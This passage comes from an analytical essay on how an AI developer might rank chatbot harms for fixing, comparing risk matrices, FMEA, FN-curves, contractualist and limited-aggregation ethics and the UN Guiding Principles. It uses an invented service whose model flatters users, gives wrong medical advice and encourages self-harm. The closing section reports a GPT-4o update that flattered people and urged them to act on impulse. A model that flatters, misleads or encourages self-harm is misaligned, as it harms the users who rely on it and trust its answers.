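| A (misleading flattery) | Negligible | Probable: Medium | Frequent: Medium | Frequent: Medium |
| B (wrong medical advice) | Marginal | Remote: Medium | Occasional: Medium | Frequent: Serious |
| C (encouraging self-harm) | Catastrophic | Improbable: Medium | Remote: Serious | Frequent: High |

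Applied to a single conversation, the table produces a three-way tie, and the equivalent of a program manager could accept C without telling anyone more senior. Applied to a week of the whole service, the table rates the same five deaths a week from C as a High risk, which only someone at the top may accept.

Whole-service figures seem better for deciding what to fix first, because a fix protects every user. But on a service with 100 million conversations a week, almost any behavior the developer knows about will probably harm somebody this week, so everything lands in the Frequent row. The matrix then ranks behaviors by severity alone, and behavior A comes last even though it has the largest expected harm.

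Per-conversation figures have the opposite problem, because the lowest band, Improbable, is too wide. It includes both a behavior that contributes to a death in one conversation in two million, or 50 deaths a week, and one that does so in one conversation in a billion, or one death every ten weeks.

Splitting a behavior in two can also lower its risk level. At 1 in 100 conversations, A is exactly at the bottom of the Probable band. If A were listed as two kinds of flattery, each at 1 in 200, both would be Occasional and drop from Medium to Low, even though the service behaves the same. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes at length an international standard on risk assessment, which lists among the method's limitations that nobody can say a given number of low risks equals a medium one.

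MIL-STD-882E cautions that its probability levels may not work for software, because engineers can't estimate a software function's failure rate from historical data as they can for hardware. For software, it instead combines severity with the amount of control the software has to determine how much analysis and testing the program must do. If the worst outcome is a death, software that runs dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to step in needs analysis down to its code. Software that only supplies information for a person's decision needs analysis of its requirements and architecture. Both need in-depth safety testing. By analogy, an AI agent that acts on its own would get closer scrutiny than a chatbot that gives advice, even if both could contribute to a death.

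The doubt about historical data applies fully to a model that nobody has used yet. It is weaker for a chatbot that people already use, because its developer can read a sample of recent conversations and count how many contain flattery.

### Severity times occurrence times detection

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways that each part of a product or process could fail and what each failure would do. AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, calls it the industry's most commonly used method of risk analysis. The team traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that checks will almost never catch the failure before it reaches a customer. The team multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and started with the failures that had the highest numbers.

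Suppose a car's brake hose could burst and kill the driver, a failure with a severity rating of 10. It rarely happens, so its occurrence rating is 2, and the checks for it are middling, so its detection rating is 5. A rattling window has a severity rating of 4, an occurrence rating of 8 and the same detection rating.

- Brake hose: 10 × 2 × 5 = 100
- Window: 4 × 8 × 5 = 160

The team would fix the window first. The ratings only rank failures, but multiplying them treats a fatal crash as two and a half times as bad as a rattle. It also treats a failure rated 8 for frequency as four times as common as one rated 2, when it may be thousands of times as common.

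Quality Digest (2020) gives an example in which the detection score makes two failures of very different severity rank equally. A failure that can kill scores 10 × 8 × 3, and one that is at worst a minor annoyance scores 3 × 8 × 10, so both come to 240. The checks catch nearly all of the lethal parts before they leave the factory, but the few that escape can kill someone.

Small disagreements about ratings can also reorder a list. Suppose a team at the chat service rates its three behaviors like this:

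| Behavior | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 | 160 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |

If one member persuades the others to rate C's occurrence 3 instead of 2, C's number rises to 210 and C moves to first place. Few people could defend a 2 over a 3 for an event that happens once in 20 million conversations.

Detection also does less to protect a chatbot's users than a factory's customers. A factory can inspect a part before shipping it, so good detection reduces the number of customers harmed. A chatbot's answer usually reaches the user at once, so unless a filter blocks it, detection only affects how soon the developer finds out. A developer who multiplies by a detection score will therefore rank behaviors that are hard to notice above behaviors that do more harm.

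Car makers knew about the problem with severity. Quality Digest explains that under the older approach, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its risk priority number. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their manuals into a joint handbook that replaced this number with an "action priority," according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023). The team still makes the three ratings, but it now looks up their combination in a table, which gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard for the method, has since introduced the same approach.

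The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and the least to detection, so it can separate the lethal failure from the annoyance that tied with it at 240. A fatal failure that almost never happens can still rate below a common moderate one. If a failure is rated High, the team has to either recommend an improvement or write down why its current controls are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software company Relyence.

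An AI developer could easily copy that last rule, which would leave a record of who decided that a dangerous behavior could wait, and why. The three ratings would help less with a long list, since they don't show which of 50 High items to fix first.

### Cox's conditions

Cox's 2008 paper examines how closely any risk matrix can agree with the product of probability and severity when both are scaled from 0 to 1. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell (the top priority) should be larger than every risk in a green cell (the lowest), a condition Cox calls weak consistency. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, works through his proofs of the condition's consequences.

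Risks of equal size lie along a falling curve, because severity must fall as probability rises to keep their product the same. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, one of these curves would cross that edge. Some risks just above the curve would be green, and some smaller risks just below it would be red, so red and green cells can't share an edge.

A red cell also can't lie in the lowest band of either axis. In a table with three equal bands on each axis, a risk with a severity of 0.9 and a probability of 0.01 falls in the corner for severe but unlikely risks, and its size is 0.009. A risk with 0.3 on both axes falls in the corner where both are low, but its size is 0.09, ten times as large. If the first corner were red and the second green, the matrix would rank the smaller risk above the larger one.

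Cox adds two more conditions. A small increase in probability and severity shouldn't move a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should have the same color, at least in the red and green cells. Only one way of coloring a three-by-three table with three colors meets all three conditions. The lowest band on each axis is green, the cell where both are highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow. In a four-by-four table, the four cells in the top corner are red.

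Under this coloring, the least likely band is green even for the worst outcomes. MIL-STD-882E breaks the rule by rating an improbable death a Medium risk, and that rating may well be right. The rule follows from the assumption that a risk is only as large as the product of its likelihood and severity. Someone who thinks a possible death always deserves a second look has no reason to accept the rule.

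Poor resolution is harder to excuse. If hazards are spread evenly over the three-by-three table, one in nine is red and five in nine are green. Colors are certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is red and the other is green, which is the case for about 12 percent of random pairs. Cox says typical matrices can compare less than 10 percent of pairs correctly and unambiguously. A developer with a long list of hazards would find most of them in one or two colors, as happened with A, B and C.

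#### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious charge concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Harmful AI behaviors tend to follow this pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, which has two bands on each axis. Risks that are high on both are high, risks that are low on both are low, and the mixed cells are medium. Frequency falls in a straight line:

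frequency = z − severity

Suppose every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated medium, and its risk (severity times frequency) is 0.035. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly, while ranking them at random would get about half right.

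Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data. They took 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry, used Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996, and gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. Although severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order. Its green cells grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the researchers found reversals only after they added invented infections to fill a gap in the data.

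They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was small, and none of the 12 infections reached the two highest risk levels, where a mistake would matter most.

It also relied on severity scores that other people might reject. HIV scored 100,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus 100, but 90 percent of donors carried Epstein-Barr and only one in a million carried HIV. Multiplying severity by frequency makes Epstein-Barr the greater risk by a factor of 900. Someone who doubts that result will take a disagreement between the matrix and the product as evidence against the product.

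Risk matrices in use often don't meet Cox's conditions. A review published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most of the oil industry papers it examined contained inconsistently colored matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The review also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

### Logarithmic bands

Cox's straight-line example depends on evenly spaced bands, which suit harmful AI behaviors badly because their frequencies can differ so much. In the chat service, A is 200,000 times as frequent as C. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes, on which each band covers values a fixed number of times larger than those in the band below. Such axes better distinguish hazards that vary over a huge range.

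If each band is ten times the last, bands also let reviewers add band numbers instead of multiplying frequency by severity. For example, 1 to 9 harms a week would be band 0, 10 to 99 would be band 1, and so on, with severity weights numbered the same way.

| Behavior | Frequency band | Severity band | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A sum of 5 means an expected harm between 100,000 and 10 million units a week. If two sums differ by two or more, the higher sum certainly means higher expected harm. If they differ by one or less, the table can't show which expected harm is higher. This applies to A and C, whose order in the previous section depended on whether a death was weighted above or below 200,000.

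The drawback is that someone still has to supply severity weights, at least to the nearest power of ten. That loses part of the appeal of bands, though a team may find it easier to agree that a death has a weight between 100,000 and a million than to agree on 250,000.

MIL-STD-882E has bands of this kind for money, with each severity category starting at ten times the one below it. Under its dollar figures and example probabilities, every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low risk has one below $1,000, so the matrix passes Cox's test of weak consistency. The middle levels are much less reliable. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is a Serious risk with an expected loss of $10, while a 90 percent chance of losing $90,000 is a Medium risk with an expected loss of $81,000.

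That is a mistake where only money is at stake, but where the severe outcome is a death, the designers may have meant to favor severity. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) objects that a matrix hides such preferences in its colors and scores. He argues that they are meaningless if the person responsible for the decision didn't choose them. In an Army matrix that he reproduces, an almost certain but negligible event scores 2.6 and an almost impossible catastrophe scores 2.8. The scores fit a formula that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and severity a weight of 0.6. The Army doesn't explain either weight, though together they determine whether something like A comes before something like C.

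A developer can reveal such hidden judgments by testing the table on pairs of cases before adopting it. If the table ranks a million cases of flattery below one death, someone in charge should be willing to say they agree with that ranking.

The wording of the bands needs similar care. Wall cites research in which people treated any probability below about 5 percent as zero. The probabilities of A, B and C per conversation are all well below that, so reviewers who work with words like "unlikely" may see no difference between one in 100 and one in 20 million. Putting figures beside the words should help.

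Baybutt (2015) warns in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* that linear axes and multiplied ranks produce risk levels that overlap. His safety consultancy, Primatech, recommends a table that covers the full range of severities and likelihoods. For the chat service, that means adding several bands above "frequent" so that five harms a week and a million a week fall in different rows. The severity scale also needs more categories at the top, because MIL-STD-882E puts one death and a million deaths in the same category.

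### Frequency-number curves

A single cell also can't represent a hazard that causes accidents of very different sizes. Engineers who study such hazards draw a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. For each number of deaths n, it shows F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *n or more* people. To judge whether a system is tolerable, they draw a limit on the same chart and check that the curve stays below it everywhere. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write the usual limit as

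C(n) = L / n^α

where L is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is how steeply the limit falls. When α is 1, accidents that kill 100 or more must be ten times as rare as those that kill ten or more. When α is 2, they must be 100 times as rare. A regulator who chooses 2 is demanding that larger accidents be disproportionately rarer.

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these limits lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. The verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by the most. Suppose L and α are both 1. A system whose curve follows the limit exactly from one death up to 100 is just tolerable, and it kills about 5.2 people a year on average. A system that has one accident every 50 years, killing 60 people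 each time, breaks the limit because accidents that large should happen no more than once in 60 years, but it kills an average of only 1.2 people a year.

The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. Evans and Høj give an example of two systems with the same limit. One has an accident every ten years that kills ten people, and the other has an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Each is exactly at its limit, so together they should be exactly at the combined limit, which is twice as high. But the combined frequency of accidents that kill ten or more is 0.11 a year, only 55 percent of the combined limit of 0.2. For accidents that kill 100 or more, the figure is 50 percent. Plotted on one chart, the two systems therefore appear to be well below the limit, although neither has any margin.

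Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the average harm from accidents. A regulator who thinks 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 separate deaths can give the single accident more weight in that average.

For AI, a steep limit also requires a decision about what counts as one accident. Behavior C contributes to 260 deaths a year, one at a time. These could count as 260 separate accidents at n = 1, or as one accident at n = 260 because a single flaw in the model caused them all. The choice doesn't change how far the service exceeds the limit when α is 1, but when α is 2, the service exceeds it by 260 times as much if the deaths count as one accident.

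## The case for putting the gravest harms first

If a developer ranks behaviors by expected harm, enough misleading flattery will outrank any number of deaths. Giving each death more weight only raises the amount of flattery required. Some people reject this result whatever the weight, because they hold that no number of trivial harms to other people can outweigh a grave harm to one person. In the invented chat service, they would put behavior C, which contributes to five deaths a week, ahead of behavior A, misleading flattery, whether A misled a million people a week or a billion.

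People who would put the gravest harms first need to explain why harms to different people don't add up, because harms within one life clearly do. Someone with two headaches is worse off than someone with one. But if two people have one headache each, nobody has two headaches, and if a million people each lose a little, perhaps nobody loses a lot.

### Jones in the transmitter room

In a well-known case from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can't free him without turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

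Scanlon concludes that they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and it is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that a person rejecting a principle may appeal only to concerns arising from what bears directly on individuals. The total loss to all viewers is not a ground for rejection, because no single viewer suffers it.

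The rescuers therefore compare complaints in pairs. If they wait, Jones can object to an hour of severe pain. If they act, a viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of football, which is clearly a weaker objection. Every other viewer has the same objection, so Jones's complaint remains the strongest however large the audience is.

A developer can rank its three behaviors the same way. Someone who will die because of C has a stronger complaint about delay than someone who will go to hospital because of B, the wrong medical advice. The person harmed by B has a stronger complaint than someone A will mislead. The order is therefore C, B, A, regardless of how often each behavior occurs.

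Not everyone shares Scanlon's reaction to the case. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006), a blog post from that year's tournament, quotes the case and comments that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. The post was at least partly a joke, but the doubt is reasonable. But Jones faces only an hour of pain, so someone could let him wait and still refuse to trade a life for any amount of football.

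Comparing complaints in pairs also leaves out how many people share the gravest one. Suppose the developer discovers behavior D, which contributes to 50 deaths a week. The strongest complaint about D is as strong as the strongest complaint about C, so the two tie. Scanlon lets the number of people affected break such ties. If the developer treated five deaths and 50 deaths as equal, the additional 45 people could object that their lives had made no difference to the decision.

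Tie-breaking applies only when the harms are equally severe. If D paralyzed 10,000 people a week instead of killing 50, C would still come first, because each paralyzed person has a weaker complaint than each person who dies. Most people would find that very hard to accept, and Scanlon himself explored a less strict view in the same book.

### Adding only harms of similar gravity

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two judgments that many people share. They think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve later reported a survey in which a substantial majority shared both judgments in similar cases, although there is little research on the question.

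Philosophers call views that fit both judgments limited aggregation, because they allow people to add up harms only when the harms are close enough in gravity. Voorhoeve's version works in stages:

1. Everyone whom help would benefit has a claim to it, and the claim is stronger the more that person stands to lose.
2. Two claims compete if nobody can satisfy both.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
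4. The right choice satisfies the largest total of relevant claims.

A harm is "strong enough" to weigh against a death if a person may save themselves from it even when that means letting a stranger die. Nobody may let a stranger die to save their own finger, so a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. But a person might be permitted to let a stranger die to avoid being bedridden for life. If so, that harm is relevant, and enough people facing it can outweigh the death.

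For the chat service, A is irrelevant to C on this test. B is the case where limited aggregation and Scanlon's strict comparison can give different rankings. Suppose for now that a hospital visit is relevant to a death, and that A is also irrelevant to B. Under the example's weights, C's five deaths are as bad as 500 hospital visits, so limited aggregation ranks B above C once B causes more than 500 visits a week.

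| Hospital visits from B per week | Expected harm | Strict comparison | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, C, B | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| 600 | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, C, A |

The supposition about B may well be false. Presumably, someone should accept a few days in hospital if avoiding them would mean letting a stranger die. So a hospital visit followed by full recovery is probably irrelevant to a death, though one that ends in permanent kidney failure might be relevant. A developer who accepts limited aggregation therefore needs to know how many of B's victims have lasting injuries, and a log that records only "hospital visit" won't include that number.

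The boundary between A and B causes a different problem, a circular ranking. Suppose flattery is relevant to a hospital visit and a hospital visit is relevant to a death, but flattery is still irrelevant to a death. With 600 hospital visits a week, A outranks B by 1,000,000 units to 600,000, and B outranks C by 600,000 to 500,000. Yet C outranks A, because A doesn't count against C. Norcross's trolley driver faces the same kind of circle.

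Voorhoeve's rule still gives an answer when all three behaviors are on the list. A's claims drop out because they compete with C's, so B comes first. But if the developer has already fixed C, A's claims count again and A comes before B. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether a third problem is still open, which would be hard to explain to the team working on B.

### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), the philosopher Joe Horton argued that limited aggregation cannot avoid problems of this general kind. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), Hart summarizes Horton's argument as a dilemma in which every version of the view leads to one of two strange results.

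The chat service can illustrate both, if we again assume that flattery affects hospital visits but not deaths. In the first example, a team has time for only one of two fixes, P and Q. After choosing, it learns that both fixes would also prevent some deaths.

| | P prevents each week | Q prevents each week | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 300 hospital visits (300,000 units) | 500,000 cases of flattery (500,000 units) | Q |
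| After the discovery | 300 hospital visits and 1 death (400,000 units) | 2 deaths (200,000 units), plus flattery that no longer counts | P |

Both fixes turned out better than the team thought, and Q improved more than P did, but the team now has to switch from Q to P. The one death that P prevents makes all the flattery irrelevant, and the two deaths that Q prevents don't make up for that. Hart states the general result that a losing group can start to win even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than the other side.

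A different version of limited aggregation avoids this by having the team cancel equal claims on the two sides before asking which of the remaining claims are relevant. One death cancels on each side, which leaves P with 300 hospital visits and Q with a death and the flattery. Since no death remains on P's side, the flattery counts again and Q still wins.

Canceling leads to the second strange result. One team can prevent either a death or a million cases of flattery, and it prevents the death. Another team can prevent either a death or 150 hospital visits. It prevents the hospital visits, because they are relevant and amount to 150,000 units, against 100,000 for the death.

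Suppose the company has to decide for both teams, and must choose either both winning options or both losing ones. The winning options together prevent a death and 150 hospital visits. The losing options together prevent a death and a million cases of flattery. The deaths cancel, and a million cases of flattery outweigh 150 hospital visits. The company should therefore do the opposite of what each team rightly chose.

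Horton's conclusion is in his title. If neither result is acceptable, people should drop the limits and always add harms up.

Hart's title claims the opposite, that the dilemma is neither fatal nor really a dilemma. Defenders of limited aggregation can point out that it emphasizes the personal point of view. What someone may ask for depends on who else needs help, and a person who has only been flattered can't decently insist on help when somebody's life is at stake. If so, there is no reason to expect separate choices to add up like sums of money. Defenders can also defend each verdict separately. Under the example's weights, preventing one death and 300 hospital visits rather than preventing two deaths is a sensible choice, and it looks odd only when compared with the team's earlier choice.

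This reply works less well for a developer than for someone facing a single emergency. Companies regularly split work between teams, merge it again and learn new facts about their fixes. If any of these changes can reverse a ranking, managers can unintentionally influence the result by how they organize the work.

Strictly putting the gravest harms first avoids both of Horton's results. Under that rule, a team compares the number of deaths, uses hospital visits only to break a tie, and considers flattery only if there is still a tie. When two choices merge, the counts at each level add, so two winning options can't combine into a losing one. The drawback is that, in the earlier case, the 10,000 paralyzed people would wait while the developer worked to prevent one death.

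### Risk before the event and after it

The argument so far has treated C's victims as people who will die, but nobody knows who they are when the developer decides what to fix. Any one conversation has only a one-in-20-million chance of contributing to a death, yet after a week five identifiable people have died. Contractualists disagree about whether the complaint that matters is about each user's tiny risk or about the loss to each person who dies.

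Scanlon took the second position, which philosophers call *ex post*, or "after the event." The developer can take this position before anyone dies, because it knows that some people will die even if it can't name them. Each of them will have lost their life, while the flattered users will have lost very little, so C comes first.

The *ex post* view seems to prohibit many socially valuable activities because they eventually kill someone. For example, a vaccine might spare each of ten million children a month of painful illness but have a one-in-ten-million chance of killing each child. On average, one child will die. That child's complaint is far stronger than any other child's complaint about a month of illness, so the view seems to forbid the vaccine. *The Luckless and the Doomed* discusses this problem but defends the view as a live option.

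Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, makes a broader version of this objection. Most unintended harm comes from ordinary, lawful conduct that puts other people at some risk. She argues that if contractualists applied their principles to all such conduct, they would have to rule out all action. Society can regulate it only by trading one person's safety against other people's freedom to act. In those trades, the number of people affected matters, and small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one, which is the kind of trade contractualists set out to reject.

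#### Frick's answer

Other contractualists judge a policy *ex ante*, or "before the event," by the prospects it gives each person. Frick (2015) developed such an account in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this account, the right policy satisfies the strongest individual claim, and each person's claim depends on the policy's expected value for them. Every child in the example has better prospects with the vaccine, so nobody has a good objection to it.

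For the chat service, the same reasoning produces the same ranking as expected harm. If every conversation carries the same risks, each user's largest expected loss comes from flattery (A), so the strongest complaint any user has is about A, followed by C and then B.

Frick's subtitle, "How to count the numbers without aggregating," explains how this can happen. If a behavior harms twice as many users, each user's chance of being harmed doubles, so each person's own prospects reflect frequency without adding up different people's losses. A developer who turned to contractualism to put deaths ahead of flattery may find that the *ex ante* version doesn't do that.

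The two rankings differ when some users face much greater risks than others. Suppose all five deaths a week come from 100,000 conversations with people in crisis. Each of those conversations then carries a one in 20,000 risk of death and an expected loss of five units, which is 500 times the loss from flattery, so C comes first. But the developer can calculate this only if it knows which conversations involve people in crisis. A developer that had never checked could honestly report that each user's risk was one in 20 million.

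*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests a way to close this loophole. It distinguishes objective risk, meaning real chance, from epistemic risk, which reflects what people don't know, and says only objective risk should weaken a complaint. Much of the one-in-20-million figure reflects the developer's ignorance about who is in crisis, so that part wouldn't weaken the complaint of someone in crisis. This seems right for C, although it would be hard to say how much of any figure is real chance when a death depends on both a chatbot's reply and a person's state of mind.

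Frick also holds, roughly, that a procedure is justified only if each action in it is justifiable when someone performs it. So even if a chatbot offered every user a good prospect on the day of its release, that wouldn't justify a dangerous reply to a user who has just described a plan for suicide, because the risk to that person is no longer tiny.

Frick's account, which came after Fried's criticism, answers part of it. The account permits risky activities when everyone they endanger can expect to gain more than they lose. It helps much less when one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. If the developer blocked all discussion of suicide, some people in crisis might be safer, but novelists, nurses and grieving relatives would lose something useful. No single policy is best for all of these groups. Someone who looks only for the strongest individual claim will side with the person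 most at risk, even if the block prevents one death in ten years and frustrates millions of people. Anyone who finds that excessive is taking into account how many people are affected, as Fried describes.

A risk that was in everyone's interest beforehand can still harm someone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view can't adequately explain why people harmed by socially useful but risky practices should receive compensation. Most people would think that the family of a user who died because of a chatbot has a complaint, but if the chatbot was justified to every user beforehand, it is unclear what that complaint would be.

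Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that no single model of risk suits every case. The *ex ante* model fits when nobody's claims conflict at the time of the decision. A software fault that could strike any user with equal probability may come close to meeting that condition, but C doesn't if the developer already knows that the danger falls mainly on people in crisis.

#### Many small risks

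Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when people face risks and make several decisions. Suppose a team decides separately for each of ten million users whether to prevent a case of misleading flattery or a one-in-ten-million chance of death. Under the example's weights, the flattery does one unit of harm and the risk carries an expected harm of a hundredth of a unit, so every user would want the team to prevent the flattery. If the team does so each time, it lets one person die on average to spare ten million people from flattery, a trade that limited aggregation would forbid as a single decision.

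Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the risk is not essential, because similar arguments work when every outcome is certain. He finds that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together. He rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about prerogatives, meaning a person's freedom to sometimes choose less than the best option. This may save limited aggregation as a view about individual choices, but it is less useful to a company that reviews its list every week and has to defend what it did over the year.

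### The UN Guiding Principles

International guidance for companies also puts severe harms first, though it relies on human rights instead of contractualism. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out how every business should behave but are not legally binding. Under Principle 24, companies that can't deal with all their harmful effects at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable."

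The commentary on Principle 14 bases severity on scale, scope and irremediable character. The United Nations' official guide to the Principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains these terms. Scale is the gravity of the effect. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect. Irremediable character covers any limits on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore them in this way.

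Scope counts the people affected, so severity partly depends on frequency, and a behavior can become more severe simply because more people use the service. An effect needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe. A might qualify through its scope of a million people a week, and C through its scale and because death is irreversible. The Principles have no formula for choosing between them. The guide tells companies to focus on effects that would cause "the greatest harm to people." Supporters of expected harm could take this to mean the largest total harm, while Scanlon's supporters could take it to mean the worst harm to any one person.

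Other passages in the guide support putting C first. One gives harm to people's life and health as an example of an effect whose severity may be self-evident. Another says that companies should always prioritize the risk of gross abuses, which include slavery and torture. A may not even count as an adverse effect on human rights, since such an effect has to remove or reduce someone's ability to enjoy a right. C threatens the right to life and B the right to health. The right closest to A is perhaps freedom of thought, which a compliment on a mediocre business plan hardly threatens.

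Under the guide, probability matters for harms that have not yet happened, but a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. A checklist for companies goes further and asks whether their systems prioritize severe potential harms regardless of how likely they are. In C's case, people are already dying, so the one-in-20-million figure is irrelevant. This reasoning is close to the *ex post* view.

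The rule works less well before a model's release. Safety staff can imagine any number of conversations that might end in a death, and if probability can't lower the priority of any of them, they will all be tied at the top of the list. Under the guide, companies should consider whether a harm could be remedied before they delay acting on it, but no death can be remedied, so someone would have to rank these cases by likelihood.

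BSR, which assesses companies' effects on human rights, combines the UN's three severity criteria with likelihood, according to its *Human Rights Assessments*. This is more practical, but it can count frequency twice, because C's rarity can lower its score for both scope and likelihood.

#### How the B-Tech project applies them to AI

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its paper *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) advises companies to consider risks to all human rights, from a product's design to its use. Those that have to set priorities should focus on the "most serious, widespread or lasting harms." The phrase restates scale, scope and irremediability, but the "or" does not specify whether a serious harm comes before a widespread one. Companies should also consult outsiders before setting priorities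 and explain their choices afterward, including, for example, a developer's decision to rank flattery above suicide.

After six months of research and consultation, the UN B-Tech Project published three papers on generative AI in 2023, one of which classifies the technology's human rights harms (*B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, 2023). B-Tech recommends that companies and governments focus on effects on internationally agreed rights. It also wants developers of advanced models to assess these effects thoroughly, because other companies build products on those models and can use the assessments to manage their own risks.

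Classifying harms helps a developer list behaviors it would otherwise miss, but doesn't rank them. A developer also can't assume that victims will get a remedy later. A 2025 United Nations report on how governments and businesses buy and use AI warned that existing ways of obtaining a remedy were struggling to keep up.

B-Tech is preparing a guide to assessing the human rights risks of individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), which reports on a panel in Geneva that July. Panelists noted that most AI products in African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere and don't reflect local conditions. Pria Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, wants human rights obligations written into the technical specifications that product teams already use. She argued that a product can comply fully with the rules where its designers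 work and still fail the people who receive it.

This affects B in particular, because its victims recover by reaching a hospital. Where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, the same wrong advice could be fatal. A developer that graded B only on data from its home market would therefore rank it too low.

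## The case for putting widespread mild harms first

Putting the gravest harms first leaves misleading flattery, behavior A in the invented chat service, at the bottom of the list however common it becomes. A developer could instead start with whatever reaches the most people. Few people would defend this as a rule in itself, since it would rank a spelling mistake that everyone sees above a death. The better arguments for it are that widespread mild harms are worse than they look, because they may accumulate unnoticed, cause a few grave harms that nobody traces back to them, or be early signs of graver failures.

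### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on a thousand instruments, each attached to a different victim. After a thousand presses, every victim is in the same severe pain as before, but no single torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, calls this one of the more useful thought experiments he knows because it seems to apply to so many situations.

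Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains that Parfit considered it a mistake in moral mathematics to believe that an act can't be wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible. In Parfit's view, such an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. A simpler reply is that at least some presses must do harm that the victims can't detect, because a thousand presses couldn't leave them in agony if no press made any victim even slightly worse off.

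A team that reviews flattery one conversation at a time could easily make the mistake Parfit described, passing every answer because each one looks harmless. The team can't rely on users to report the problem either. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, the researchers' term for excessive agreement and flattery. The developer also has less of an excuse than any one torturer, who pressed only one button, because a single decision about training can produce all of A's million cases a week.

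But the example supports putting A first less than it seems. Parfit's victims end up in severe pain because each of them receives all thousand turns of the switch, while A's million cases mostly affect different people. Someone who refuses to add up small losses across people can therefore condemn the torturers and still rank A last. In the invented service, a user who has 1,000 conversations a year encounters A about ten times and loses about ten units, compared with 1,000 units for one hospital visit.

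Some philosophers are willing to treat tiny harms to many people as a serious wrong. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people may sometimes be liable to be killed in their defense.

The total harm to one user may also exceed the sum of the separate harms. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, argue that repeated distortions compound because people who act on a false belief change their circumstances and make their next decision from there. A flattered founder who borrows against her house will be deeper in debt when she asks her next question. The researchers couldn't test this idea because they analyzed each conversation separately.

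### What OpenAI's launch metrics missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

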